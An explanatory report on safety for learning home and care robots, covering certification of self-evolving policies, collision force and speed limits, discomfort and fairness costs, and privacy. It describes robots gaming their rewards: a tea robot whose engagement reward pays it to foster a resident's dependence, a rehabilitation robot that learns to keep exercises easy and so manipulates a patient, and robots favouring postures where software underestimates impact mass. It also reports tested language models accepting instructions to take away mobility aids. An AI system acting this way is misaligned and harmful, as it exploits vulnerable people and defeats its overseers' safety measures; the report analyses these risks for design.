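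A robot that keeps learning may behave differently six months after an assessor examines it. BS 8611 addressed this problem in its first edition. Two identical robots can learn different things in different homes, so designers and operators should be able to identify how each one has changed. China's draft proposes a unique identifier for every humanoid, which would help them keep records of these changes. The Robot Report's list of the main changes to ISO 10218 includes nothing on continued learning.

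The EU Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. If the tea robot's shield used a trained neural network to detect the woman's hand, the manufacturer would probably need an outside assessor. If the shield used a conventional sensor instead, a learned policy for serving tea might not trigger the requirement. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the shield.

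It is less clear whether a policy still counts as self-evolving once training has stopped. Intertek (2025), which certifies products, believes that a policy trained by reinforcement learning does, even if the manufacturer has frozen it. If this reading is right, a manufacturer could not avoid the outside assessment by freezing the policy. Freezing would still make the assessment more meaningful, because the robot in the home would have the same policy that the assessor tested.

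The AI Act instead requires a new assessment when a system has undergone a substantial modification. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, describes this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the manufacturer of the tea robot states at the start that the robot will learn a suitable approach speed for each resident, between 0.1 and 0.3 metres per second. Learning within that range would probably need no new assessment, but learning to lift people out of chairs probably would. The Act sets no numerical threshold for how much change requires another assessment, so manufacturers have to choose their own, at least initially.

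High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether a robot's learning over a year in someone's home would count as such a change.

### Whether restrictions withhold useful help

Critics of restrictions can point to 1X's rule that NEO may not pick up hot things. The rule prevents scalds, but it also stops the robot from picking up lukewarm tea in a lidded cup if the company counts that as hot. If nobody else can help, the woman might carry the kettle herself, which could be more dangerous than letting the robot do it. Menon and colleagues note that assistive robots can help people with frailty or dementia keep living at home, so a strict enough rule could take away someone's independence.

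Restrictions can also be condescending. *GrandGuard* (2026), a study of chatbots for older people, describes a core challenge as protecting users without assuming they are incapable. If the Swiss home forbade all residents to walk back alone, it would treat even those who can manage the corridor as incapable.

Rules are also slow to change. Revising ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, while a company can send a new control policy to thousands of robots overnight. Robots and their software changed a great deal during the revision.

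Supporters can reply that restrictions don't have to be permanent or the same for everyone. A care home could let the robot serve lukewarm tea in lidded cups to residents with a steady grip, review the rule every three months and relax it if the records showed no spills. This is more precise than a manufacturer's ban and much faster than legislation. Lawmakers can then concentrate on matters that change slowly, such as who must assess the robot and who is liable when it hurts someone.

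This reply is fairly convincing for spills and collisions, because staff can count them. It is weaker for the cancelled visit, because the manager who decides how to use the robot also saves money by cutting the carer's hours, and the robot's records would show only that the tea arrived on time. A relative or an inspector would have to ask how often anyone still sits down with her.

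## Can the risk of injury be stated as a speed or force limit?

Injury is the easiest of the three harms to put into numbers, and the safety standards for industrial robots already contain a formula for it. Engineers start from the force at which a body part begins to hurt and calculate how fast the robot may be moving when it hits that part. The formula appeared in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, as part of power and force limiting, the only one of the specification's four operating modes that accounts for physical contact. Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 now repeats the specification's contact limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of these limits (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

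A speed or force limit represents the risk of injury fairly well when a blunt robot arm hits a healthy adult's forearm. It is less reliable for sharp objects and frail people, and it does not cover burns from hot drinks such as tea.

### From a pain threshold to a speed

The calculation begins with F, the largest force a body part may receive. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) uses the specification's limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow to the back of the hand.

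The formula then treats the flesh as a spring of stiffness k, which for the back of the hand is 75,000 newtons per metre. A force of 280 newtons compresses this spring by 3.7 millimetres and stores an energy of

U = F² / 2k = 0.52 joules,

close to the 0.49 joules that the standard lists for the hand.

The collision itself involves two masses. The robot has an effective mass m_R, which is the mass it presents along the direction of impact, and moves at speed v towards a body part of effective mass m_H that is at rest. If the person is moving too, v is their relative speed. The flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The force is greatest at this moment, and the flesh has absorbed

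½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v².

Setting this equal to U gives the highest permitted speed,

v = F × √( (m_R + m_H) / (k m_R m_H) ).

The standard's derivation assumes that the two bodies stick together after the impact, and critics have questioned that assumption. Zanella and colleagues show that the limit doesn't depend on it, because the force peaks before the bodies bounce apart or stick together.

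A body part trapped against a table or wall cannot recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and the formula simplifies to v = F / √(k m_R).

Suppose the tea robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms and hits the woman's forearm. The standard gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, more than its anatomical mass of about 1.4, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The energy limit for a blunt contact is 1.3 joules. If her arm can move away, the speed limit is √(2 × 1.3 × 6/8) = 1.4 metres per second. If the armrest traps her arm, it falls to √(2 × 1.3/4) = 0.8 metres per second.

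Even 0.8 metres per second may be too fast. The standard allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second as in sustained ones, and the 1.3-joule figure is for a short contact. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the lower, sustained force limit wherever clamping is possible. Halving the force limit reduces the allowed speed to 0.4 metres per second.

Sharp objects lower the limit much further. The table assumes the same 4-kilogram arm and uses the energy limits in SARA shield, the checking system from Munich.

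| Contact with the forearm | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, arm free to move | 1.3 J | 1.4 m/s |
| Blunt, arm clamped | 1.3 J | 0.8 m/s |
| Thin sheet, arm clamped | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Wedge, arm clamped | 0.05 J | 0.16 m/s |
| Sharp edge, arm clamped | 0.02 J | 0.1 m/s |

Engineers often treat 0.25 metres per second as a safe speed, and the standard has a reduced-speed mode based on it. At that speed the arm carries ½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 joules. This is a tenth of the blunt limit for the forearm, but it exceeds the 0.11-joule limit for the face and all three clamped limits for sharp shapes. A heavier robot carries more energy at the same speed, and Thumm and colleagues cite evidence that heavy robots exceed the force limits at 0.25 metres per second even when blunt.

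SARA shield is stricter than the formula because it compares the blunt limit with all of the robot's kinetic energy, not just the part that the flesh absorbs. It would therefore hold this arm to 0.8 metres per second even when the woman's forearm is free. Zanella and colleagues consider this needlessly cautious in general, because it treats every person as if they were clamped. In a care home, the lower speed seems reasonable because the shield then doesn't require a value for her effective mass.

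### The people and animals behind the thresholds

The pain thresholds come partly from the University of Mainz, where researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. They pressed slowly and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. A collision is much faster, so the standard doubles the thresholds for short contacts.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the limits as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. The team exposed 112 people to impacts and pinching with blunt and semi-sharp surfaces to obtain limits from direct experiments. Researchers in South Korea have also measured pain directly. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) used a purpose-built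 collision machine on 90 men at 15 places on the body. For *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues pressed slowly on 40 healthy men and recorded when pain began and when it became unbearable. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured the forces at which impacts become painful.

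With data of this kind, standards bodies could replace a single limit with a distribution showing what share of people would feel pain at a given force. A care home could then choose a limit at which a smaller share of people would feel pain than at a factory's limit.

Researchers can't cut volunteers to study sharp objects, so they use animal tissue. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) tested sharp impactors by dropping them onto pig dew claws, which stood in for human fingers, and onto chicken drumsticks. It concluded that clamped contact below 0.5 metres per second seems feasible without open wounds or broken bones, as does contact at up to 1 metre per second for some robot masses. Thumm and colleagues based their clamped limits for sharp shapes on this work, but made them far stricter. At 0.5 metres per second, the 4-kilogram arm carries 0.5 joules, 25 times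 their limit for an edge. This is probably because one energy limit for all robots has to fit the most damaging combination of mass and speed, whereas the original data give a separate speed for each mass.

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports similar tests on pig tissue that could recoil, at speeds from 0.25 to 2 metres per second. The impactors included a wedge with a right-angled edge and a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick. According to Thumm and colleagues' summary, critical skin injuries began at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that caused them in clamped contact, or 25 to 400 times the energy for a given mass. Their shield raises its limits by less than this. For sharp contact with the hand, its energy limits are 8 to 40 times higher when the hand is free than when it is clamped, which corresponds to about 3 to 6 times the speed.

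Pig skin is an imperfect substitute for human skin because it is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand. A specimen could therefore be tougher or more delicate than the hand it represents.

The larger gap is that the studies left out some of the people a home robot would serve. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the Korean studies of 2019 and 2022 tested only men. None of the three included children or frail people. An 80-year-old's skin may tear at a force that only bruises a factory worker. If diabetes has numbed someone's hands, they might not feel pain until after an injury, so a threshold based on pain would not protect them.

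If engineers keep the adult energy limit, the formula also permits a robot to hit a child's forearm faster than an adult's. For an assumed effective mass of 0.7 kilograms, the permitted speed for free contact rises from 1.4 to 2.1 metres per second, because a lighter arm is easier to push aside. A sensible limit for children would need its own force and stiffness values, which experiments on adults can't provide.

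### Pain or injury as the criterion

The standard bases its limits on pain because pain is assumed to begin before injury, so a robot that never causes pain should never injure anyone. Pain is also easier to study, since a volunteer can say "stop" before any damage occurs.

Injury varies less from person to person than reported pain does, and using it as the criterion for a limit would let robots work faster. But Zanella and colleagues find hardly any accurate data on mild injuries. Most estimates come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide information on skull fractures but not on bruises.

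For blunt contact, the margin between pain and serious injury looks large. In the pig experiments, finger bones broke at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons, at least three and a half times the 280-newton limit for a hand. Sharp contact does not have that margin. Thumm and colleagues report that the standard's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when an edge hit a clamped specimen. A limit based on pain is therefore reasonable for the robot's padded forearm, but a knife or a broken cup needs one based on skin damage.

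Contact area explains much of the difference. Volunteers' pain depends on pressure, and the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. Rustler and colleagues put the pain thresholds for the human arm at 100 to 300 newtons per square centimetre. ContactRL, which trained a robot arm to take objects from a person's palm, uses a limit of 50 newtons, less than a fifth of the standard's force limit for a brief blow to the hand. That force would probably not hurt if it were spread over one square centimetre, but the end of a screw might concentrate it on a tenth of that area, producing 500 newtons per square centimetre, which is above the arm's pain thresholds.

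### How heavy the robot is in a collision

The standard estimates the robot's effective mass by adding half the mass of its moving parts to the mass of whatever the robot carries. This is easy to calculate but ignores posture. An arm with a bent elbow can fold when it hits someone, while a straight arm that strikes along its own length pushes with much more of its mass.

A better estimate uses the robot's joint angles. For a contact in direction u, the effective mass is

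m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u),

where M describes how the robot's mass resists movement at each joint, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The result changes as the arm moves.

The choice makes a practical difference. If a robot arm hits a human arm at 0.5 metres per second, and the human arm has a mass of 5.6 kilograms and the stiffness of the back of the hand, the formula gives a force of 280 newtons for an effective robot mass of 16.5 kilograms and 209 newtons for 4 kilograms. The first robot is at its limit, while the second could move a third faster before reaching it.

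Rustler and colleagues measured the time saved on a real UR10e arm covered in pressure-sensitive pads. The robot stopped when a pad detected a collision, and they varied how sensitive the pads were. With every pad at its most sensitive, a run took 9.96 seconds on average. Setting the sensitivity using the standard's mass estimate cut this to 8.04 seconds, and using the calculated effective mass cut it to 7.28 seconds. The trials measured productivity and used an obstacle in place of a person, so they don't show that the faster settings are equally safe.

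The standard's estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than necessary but protects people. In some postures the estimate is too low, and the permitted speed may be dangerous. Zanella and colleagues warn that the calculated mass can also be wrong, for example if the robot picks up something of unknown weight. A speed limit that engineers calculated for a cup could be invalid for a full teapot.

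### When energy is not enough

Energy is a convenient measure because it combines mass and speed in one number, but it does not determine how much a contact hurts. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. Setting separate limits for each shape, as SARA shield does, addresses part of this problem, but it requires the robot to identify what it is holding and which side of the object faces the person.

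A robot can stay within an energy limit and still make a sudden, violent movement, so some researchers also limit its power, the rate at which it delivers energy. Even with these limits, a robot that keeps pressing after an impact needs a separate routine to release the pressure, such as the one in SARA shield.

The collision model also assumes that the robot hits the body head-on. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) studied shearing, in which an object strikes at an angle and drags across the skin, in 1,080 tests on pig claws and paws. Besides cutting skin, a thin sheet injured tendons twice, at 1.5 and 2 metres per second. The standard formula permits 1.4 metres per second for a blunt blow to a free forearm, only slightly below the lower of those speeds, so a robot carrying a tray with a thin metal rim should not use the blunt limit.

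Other hazards have no place in the formula at all:

- **Falls.** When a heavy robot hits a light limb, the flesh absorbs only a little of the robot's energy, and the robot keeps moving. A push that causes no pain could still unbalance someone who walks with a frame. The robot may also fall on her. If a 30-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 147 joules, more than 100 times the limit for a forearm.
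- **Hot liquid.** A scald depends on the temperature of the tea, the amount and how long it stays on the skin. A nudge of a few newtons could tip the cup.
- **Fingers.** A gripper can trap a finger or bend it backwards. The arm may be standing still at the time, so its speed and kinetic energy would both be zero.

Engineers can also set numerical limits for these hazards, such as a maximum tilt for the cup or a maximum serving temperature. They would need separate experiments to choose these limits, even if they lowered the arm's speed limit.

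### The dispute at Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, in a case that centers on the impact forces of a humanoid robot. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also alleges that it rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

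According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a stainless-steel refrigerator door. Figure AI says it dismissed him for "poor performance" and will "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court, according to Notebookcheck. The press does not seem to have reported a ruling or settlement since, so neither account has been established.

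Even if the test figures are right, they measure what the robot can do, and many useful machines are strong enough to kill. A robot that lifts people out of chairs needs considerable strength. Safety depends mainly on whether something reliably keeps the robot's force below the limits near people. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as alleged, is more relevant to this than the skull comparison, because the robot would have used dangerous force when nobody intended it to.

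### Giving the limit to a learning robot

In a constrained Markov decision process, engineers can set the cost to 1 whenever the robot hits someone with more energy than the limit for that body part. Counting these breaches detects rare hard blows that a limit on average energy would miss.

But a robot that rarely touches anyone would have few breaches to learn from. Engineers can instead count a breach before contact, whenever the robot could reach the woman and has more energy than the limit allows for hitting her. SARA shield checks for the same condition.

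A control barrier function can enforce the same rule while the robot is running. For the clamped forearm, the function, h, is 1.3 joules minus the robot's kinetic energy. At 0.7 metres per second, the 4-kilogram robot arm has 0.98 joules, so h is 0.32 joules. With a gain of 2 per second, the arm's energy may rise by at most 0.64 joules per second, which limits its acceleration to about 0.23 metres per second squared.

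Another method, the energy tank, limits how much energy the controller can put into the arm. The software starts with a fixed amount and subtracts what the controller uses. When none is left, the controller can't add any more. Zanella and colleagues cite a study in which a robot learned its task within such a limit through deep reinforcement learning, and they note that the limit can hold during training as well as afterwards. The starting amount is hard to choose. Lifting a 0.3-kilogram cup of tea by half a metre takes about 1.5 joules, already more than the forearm limit, so the software has to account for lifting separately or the robot will stop halfway. Engineers could avoid this by starting with a large amount, but then the tank would no longer protect anyone.

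Under an energy limit, unlike a fixed speed limit, the robot can also move faster by changing its posture. If bending the elbow reduces the arm's effective mass from 4 kilograms to 2, the clamped limit rises from 0.8 to 1.1 metres per second. A robot rewarded for speed will tend to learn such postures, as well as postures in which the software underestimates the effective mass, so engineers should measure the impact forces in the postures that the trained robot uses.

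## Can discomfort, unfairness and dependence be measured as costs?

Engineers cannot measure discomfort, unfairness or dependence directly, as they can the force of a blow. They have to measure a proxy, such as distance, number of turns or time, and show that it tracks the harm closely enough. They have made the most progress with discomfort, less with unfair treatment, and very little with dependence and manipulation.

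### Discomfort as a matter of distance

Most costs for discomfort are based on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. *Integrating Perceptions* uses a version in which the intimate zone extends to 0.46 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.7 metres, with the public zone beyond that. A proxemic cost penalises the robot for coming too close, but designers disagree about what should count besides distance.

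*EmoBipedNav* (Zhu, Raju and colleagues, 2025) makes the distance a robot should keep from a person depend on the person's apparent emotion. Its two-legged robot, Digit, should stay 0.2 metres from someone who looks happy, 0.35 metres if they look neutral, and 0.5 metres if they look angry, sad, fearful or surprised. It loses 0.1 points for every walking step it takes closer than that, however close it gets. The distances draw on psychological experiments in which people stayed further from angry or sad individuals than from happy ones. The experiments measured how much room people give an angry person, which may differ from how much room the angry person wants.

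Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, used a formula that psychologists had fitted to behavioural experiments. The discomfort score for a robot at distance d from a person is

score = min( A × P / (10.18 d²), 1 ),

where A is the robot's influence and P the person's. For the person,

P = 0.438 × max(cos θ, 0) + 0.630 + 1.430 w.

θ is the angle between the direction the person faces and the line to the robot, and w is half the width of her body as seen from the robot. The formula for A is the same except that its first two numbers are 0.321 and 0.856. The cosine term gives the space in front of the person a higher cost than the space behind.

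A third design adds speed. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) subtract

0.15 × max(0, 1 − d/0.5) × (1 + v/v_max)

at each time step for each person, where v is the robot's speed and v_max its top speed. At 0.4 metres from someone, the robot loses 0.045 points per step at half speed and 0.06 at full speed. But it needs twice as many steps to cover the same ground at half speed. If that takes ten slow steps or five fast ones, the totals are 0.45 and 0.30, so the faster pass costs less overall. The penalty also starts very late. The simulator gives a person's body a radius of 0.4 metres and the robot a radius of 0.2, so their outlines already overlap when the centres are 0.5 metres apart. A separate reward for stopping when somebody is within 1.5 metres ahead probably does more to keep the robot at a polite distance.

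### One pass-by, two rankings

Suppose the woman is standing in a corridor with a neutral expression, and the robot has to cross at a right angle to the direction she is facing. It can pass 1.0 metre in front of her or 0.9 metres behind her, measured between their centres.

EmoBipedNav measures distance from edge to edge and gives the robot and the person a radius of 0.3 metres each, so its neutral zone extends to 0.95 metres between centres. Only the pass behind her enters this zone. At top speed, Digit would take about four steps inside the zone on that pass and lose about 0.4 points, nearly as much as the 0.5 points it gets for reaching the goal.

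Under the RLSLM formula, A is 1.106 at the closest point of each pass. P is 1.476 in front of her and 1.038 behind her. The pass in front scores 1.106 × 1.476 / 10.18 = 0.160, and the pass behind scores 1.106 × 1.038 / (10.18 × 0.81) = 0.139.

| Path | EmoBipedNav penalty | RLSLM score at the closest point | Speed-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m in front | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.9 m behind | about 0.4 | 0.139 | 0 |

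All else being equal, a robot trained on the first measure would pass in front of her, and one trained on the second would pass behind her. The third measure is the same for both paths.

Neither ranking is obviously right. Staying out of the space in front of people makes sense in a corridor, where they are about to walk into it. But the same formula would tend to send the tea robot behind the woman's armchair, where it is most likely to startle her.

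Researchers also disagree about whether the direction a person faces should count. When Kou and colleagues removed the cosine term, their simulated agent passed in front of people in 23 of 42 scenes, compared with 5 when they kept it. But Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) found in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* that a field that ignores direction worked better for training. They tested their robots only in simulation, with measures such as distance and smoothness, so their finding doesn't show what people prefer.

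Their reward also shows the difference between guiding a robot and limiting it. At each step, the robot loses 15 times any increase in its intrusion score, or gains 15 times any decrease. If the score rises from 0 to 0.2 as the robot approaches someone, the robot loses 3 points, then regains them as it leaves and the score returns to 0. Apart from discounting, the losses and gains cancel out over the whole pass. The reward can still help the robot learn, and it improved the social measures in simulation. But an engineer who wanted to cap the discomfort in an episode would have to add up the score itself rather than its changes.

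These designs all put discomfort into the reward, where its weight has to balance it against speed, and none sets such a cap. With larger penalties in EmoBipedNav, such as 0.6 points per step, Digit intruded less but took longer to arrive. To set a cap, engineers would need evidence from people about which score is unacceptable.

### How well the scores match what people report

Kou and colleagues tested their method, RLSLM, on 30 university students and staff aged 18 to 29. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and stood still while an agent with audible footsteps walked past. Each person rated 150 passes, one for each of three methods in 50 scenes. RLSLM's paths averaged 4.21 out of 5, which was 1.12 points higher than the better of the two older methods.

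That is a large difference, but the scale mixed comfort with other qualities. The top rating meant "socially considerate and highly rational", so a participant could mark down a polite path for being too long. Kou and colleagues don't report how closely the discomfort scores correlated with the ratings. The trial is good evidence that people liked the paths, but it doesn't show that a pass with a score of 0.160 feels worse than one with 0.139.

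*Integrating Perceptions* compared a score with people's answers directly. Its index combines physical safety with perceived safety. For a robot and a person who are getting closer at speed v, it is

index = [ (d − v²/2a − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46) ]^ρ,

kept between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). The term v²/2a is the distance the robot needs to stop if it brakes at rate a. The exponent ρ describes the person, and a higher value means that she needs more distance to feel safe.

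If a robot 2 metres away approaches at 0.75 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the bracket equals 0.39. The fitted ρ averaged 0.29 for the volunteers who played casualties and 0.97 for those who played bystanders, and was 2.87 for the most cautious bystander. The index for this approach is therefore 0.76 for the average casualty, 0.40 for the average bystander and 0.07 for the most cautious one, so a robot that used the same ρ for everybody would misjudge many of them.

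In the trial, 61 people with an average age of 20 each went through six runs. The fitted index correlated at 0.45 with bystanders' general sense of safety and at 0.51 with casualties', so it accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in their answers. The researchers had fitted ρ to other answers from the same people, so the index would probably do worse with someone new. They calculated the personal values of ρ after the trial, so the robot did not adapt to anyone during it.

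The index can also move in the opposite direction from what people report. The paper concludes from a fall in the index, from 0.88 to 0.83, that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe. The evidence for this is weak, because the casualties' own ratings rose over the same period, from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. A robot that used the index as a cost would have become more cautious around people who were getting used to it.

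### A guaranteed share of the robot's help

Unfairness is easier to measure when a robot distributes something countable. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that divides its help between people with different levels of skill.

A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. Here each teammate takes the place of a machine, and the payout is how well that person does with the robot's help. A standard algorithm always picks the person with the highest value of

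average result so far + 2 √(ln T / n),

where T is the total number of turns in the task and n is the number that person has had. The second term favours people the robot knows little about, but it shrinks as they get more turns. The weaker teammate eventually gets hardly any help.

Claure and colleagues added a constraint that everyone must receive at least a share v of the turns. The strict version divides the task into blocks of 1/v turns and reserves one turn in each block for every person. With two people and a share of 25%, each block has four turns. One is reserved for each person, and the algorithm can assign the other two freely. After t turns, everyone has had a share of at least v − 1/t. A looser version assigns turns at random, with probabilities set so that the minimum holds only on average, and an unlucky person could wait a long time.

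Suppose the tea robot earns 9 points for serving the woman and 7 for serving her neighbour with the tremor. With a guaranteed share of 25%, he gets a quarter of the deliveries and the average reward falls from 9 to 8.5. The algorithm's mathematical guarantees don't cover this loss, because they apply only to the turns it can assign freely. The number of residents also limits the share that each can be guaranteed, which in a home of 40 is at most 2.5% of deliveries.

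The researchers tested the strict version online with 282 people, who played a modified game of Tetris in pairs. They told the players that a robot would decide who controlled the next seven pieces. The guaranteed share of turns was 25%, 33% or 50%. Weaker players trusted the system more at 33% than at 25%. Their trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but not significantly. Teams did not score significantly worse when the turns were more equal, although the researchers had expected them to.

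However, the three shares made no significant difference to how fair players thought the system was. Only a later comparison within the 25% group found a gap. Weaker players rated the fairness of their own share 3.97 out of 7, and stronger players rated theirs 4.82. One player thought it made sense for the better player to get more turns, but still felt it was unfair. The constraint guarantees turns, but people evidently judge fairness by more than that. In a care home, they might also judge it by need, so equal deliveries could be unfair to a resident who cannot fetch anything herself.

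The game lasted only 30 turns and involved no physical robot. Even so, this is the clearest case of a social harm that engineers can write as a real limit. They can count the neighbour's share of deliveries and see that it has fallen to zero without asking him how he feels.

### Testing robots for discrimination

A robot can still treat someone worse during each turn, even if that person is guaranteed a share of turns. Robots that rely on large models can pick up prejudice from the text and images those models were trained on. In 2022, Andrew Hundt and others tested a robot program built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It identified Black people in images as "human" less often than people of other races, and chose women as "doctors" less often than men.

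Those tasks were far from what a home robot does. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) therefore tested language models on decisions closer to everyday use, such as how near to come to someone, which facial expression to show, and whom to help in a rescue or at home. They varied the person's described race, gender, disability, nationality and religion, alone and in combination. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". In a separate safety test, every model tested accepted some harmful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids.

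These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current models discriminate. The method is still useful because an engineer could run the same task twice, changing only the description of the person, and use the difference in the robot's behaviour as a cost. If the robot stopped 0.8 metres from one woman and 1.2 metres from another whose description added only that she was mute, the cost would be 0.4. Somebody has to decide beforehand which differences to allow, because some are considerate. For example, a robot should approach a deaf resident from the front even if it approaches others from the side.

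Discrimination can also lead to injury. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which software for detecting people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A shield that relied on such software would protect those people less, even if it calculated speed and distance perfectly. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe auditing these components as still an open question, and they also ask how to evaluate fairness when a robot divides its attention unequally among a group.

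### Why a reward for engagement can create dependence

Manufacturers may want people to use their robots often, and usage is easy to measure. Suppose the tea robot earns 1 point for every drink it brings, and the woman asks for two drinks a day if she keeps walking to the kitchen but six if she gets out of the habit. Over 30 days, the robot earns 60 points if she keeps the habit and 180 if she loses it. A robot that maximises such a reward over a long enough period gains from making her need it more. It might offer to go whenever she starts to get up.

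A robot can manipulate people without anyone intending it. Andriella and colleagues distinguish manipulation that designers build in, by making engagement or compliance the goal, from manipulation that emerges as the robot adapts to a user. A rehabilitation robot might learn that a patient stays longer when the exercises are easy, and stop suggesting the difficult ones that would help him. His longer sessions then become new training data that seems to confirm the choice. The problem doesn't show up in the usual measures of success, because the patient uses the robot often and seems satisfied.

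A robot's body may make this worse. Andriella and colleagues cite healthcare research in which people trusted physical robots more than tablets and were more likely to follow their instructions. Some other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character or a smart speaker. Andriella and colleagues also describe an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. Such dependence causes further harm if the robot breaks or the manufacturer withdraws it.

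They make five recommendations:

- Check whether the robot needs to adapt to individuals at all.
- Design against excessive trust and engagement, for example by restricting emotional appeals unless the user or a carer has allowed them.
- Let users see what the robot has inferred about them and override what it does.
- Audit its models of users for bias throughout its working life.
- Decide who is responsible when it causes harm.

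The second recommendation affects training. Andriella and colleagues want robots to keep trying alternatives instead of always repeating what has pleased the user, so that an early wrong guess about her doesn't become permanent. They add that these experiments should be gradual for people who find unpredictability distressing, such as some autistic children.

They do not turn dependence or manipulation into a constraint, and neither do the experiments on discomfort and fairness described above. Doing so would require measurements that Andriella and colleagues list as open questions, including how a robot could tell meaningful engagement from frequent use, long use or attachment, and which behavioural or bodily signs reliably indicate too much trust.

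Dependence may be the easier of the two to limit, because engineers can cap how many drinks the robot brings. But the cap has to cover weeks or months, while a training episode may last less than a minute, so the robot would need to keep a record across handovers.

Manipulation is harder to measure because it depends on whose interests the robot serves, which a recording of its words may not reveal. Suppose a robot tells a woman, "Your daughter would be pleased if you did your exercises." This may be kind encouragement if she wants to get stronger, but it is manipulative if the aim is to give the company longer sessions to report to investors.

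### Whether a rough score is better than none

A robot trained on any of these costs learns to reduce the score, which may not reduce the harm. *EmoBipedNav*'s benchmark measures "discomfort" as the number of steps the robot takes inside certain zones, including zones around static obstacles, so the score can rise even when no person is nearby. Often the easiest way for a robot to lower a discomfort score is to avoid people altogether. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2025) noticed this in *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning*, when they trained a simulated robot to join a queue. If the robot considered only the social cost, it would keep away from everyone, so they had to combine that cost with the goal of reaching the counter.

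Eirale and colleagues also point out that many social rules depend on what people are doing. Walking between two people is rude if they are talking, even when there is plenty of room. Their robot learned not to cut the queue only because the researchers had drawn an invisible box around it and penalized the robot for crossing the box. They assumed how bad cutting the queue was rather than learning it from people.

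Norms also differ between people and cultures. Andriella and colleagues say that some older adults find robot companions infantilising, and warn that training data mostly reflect Western, educated and wealthy populations. Similarly, most participants in the trials on comfort and perceived safety were students. An engineer cannot learn from any of these trials how close a robot should come to an 80-year-old who cannot easily move away.

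The best reply is that training gives no weight to a harm without a number, so leaving out discomfort because it is hard to measure sets its cost at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Soualhi and colleagues observe that a robot optimises comfort only indirectly if the reward leaves it out. For example, a robot rewarded only for speed will pass as close to people as it can without hitting them.

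This reply is convincing for discomfort and for shares of help. The two proxemic measures disagree about passes at 0.9 and 1.0 metres, but both would penalise a pass at 0.7 metres, whether in front of the woman or behind her. Even a crude count would show that the neighbour never gets tea. The reply is much less convincing for dependence and manipulation, where the available measures can improve as the harm gets worse. An engineer who treated long conversations as a sign of well-being would reward the robot for making her dependent. Until someone finds a better measure, restrictions on use and regular visits from a person who knows her are safer than relying on a flawed one.

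Fitting the scores to each person would partly answer the objection that norms differ. The robot could start with cautious distances and adjust them as it learned how a person reacts, much as engineers could replace the average ρ with that person's own value. To do this, the robot would have to recognise the person, watch their face and keep a record of what frightens them.

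## Can the information a robot reveals about people be bounded?

If the robot keeps a record of what frightens the woman in the armchair, other people could get hold of it. Information about her can leave the robot by four routes:

- **Recordings.** The robot or its manufacturer stores images, sound or other sensor data.
- **Training updates.** The robot uses her data to work out how a shared policy should change, and sends the change to a server.
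- **The trained policy.** Anyone with a copy of the policy can run it and see what it learned from her.
- **Visible behaviour.** A neighbour who sees the robot take a pill box to her room every evening learns something about her health without touching a computer.

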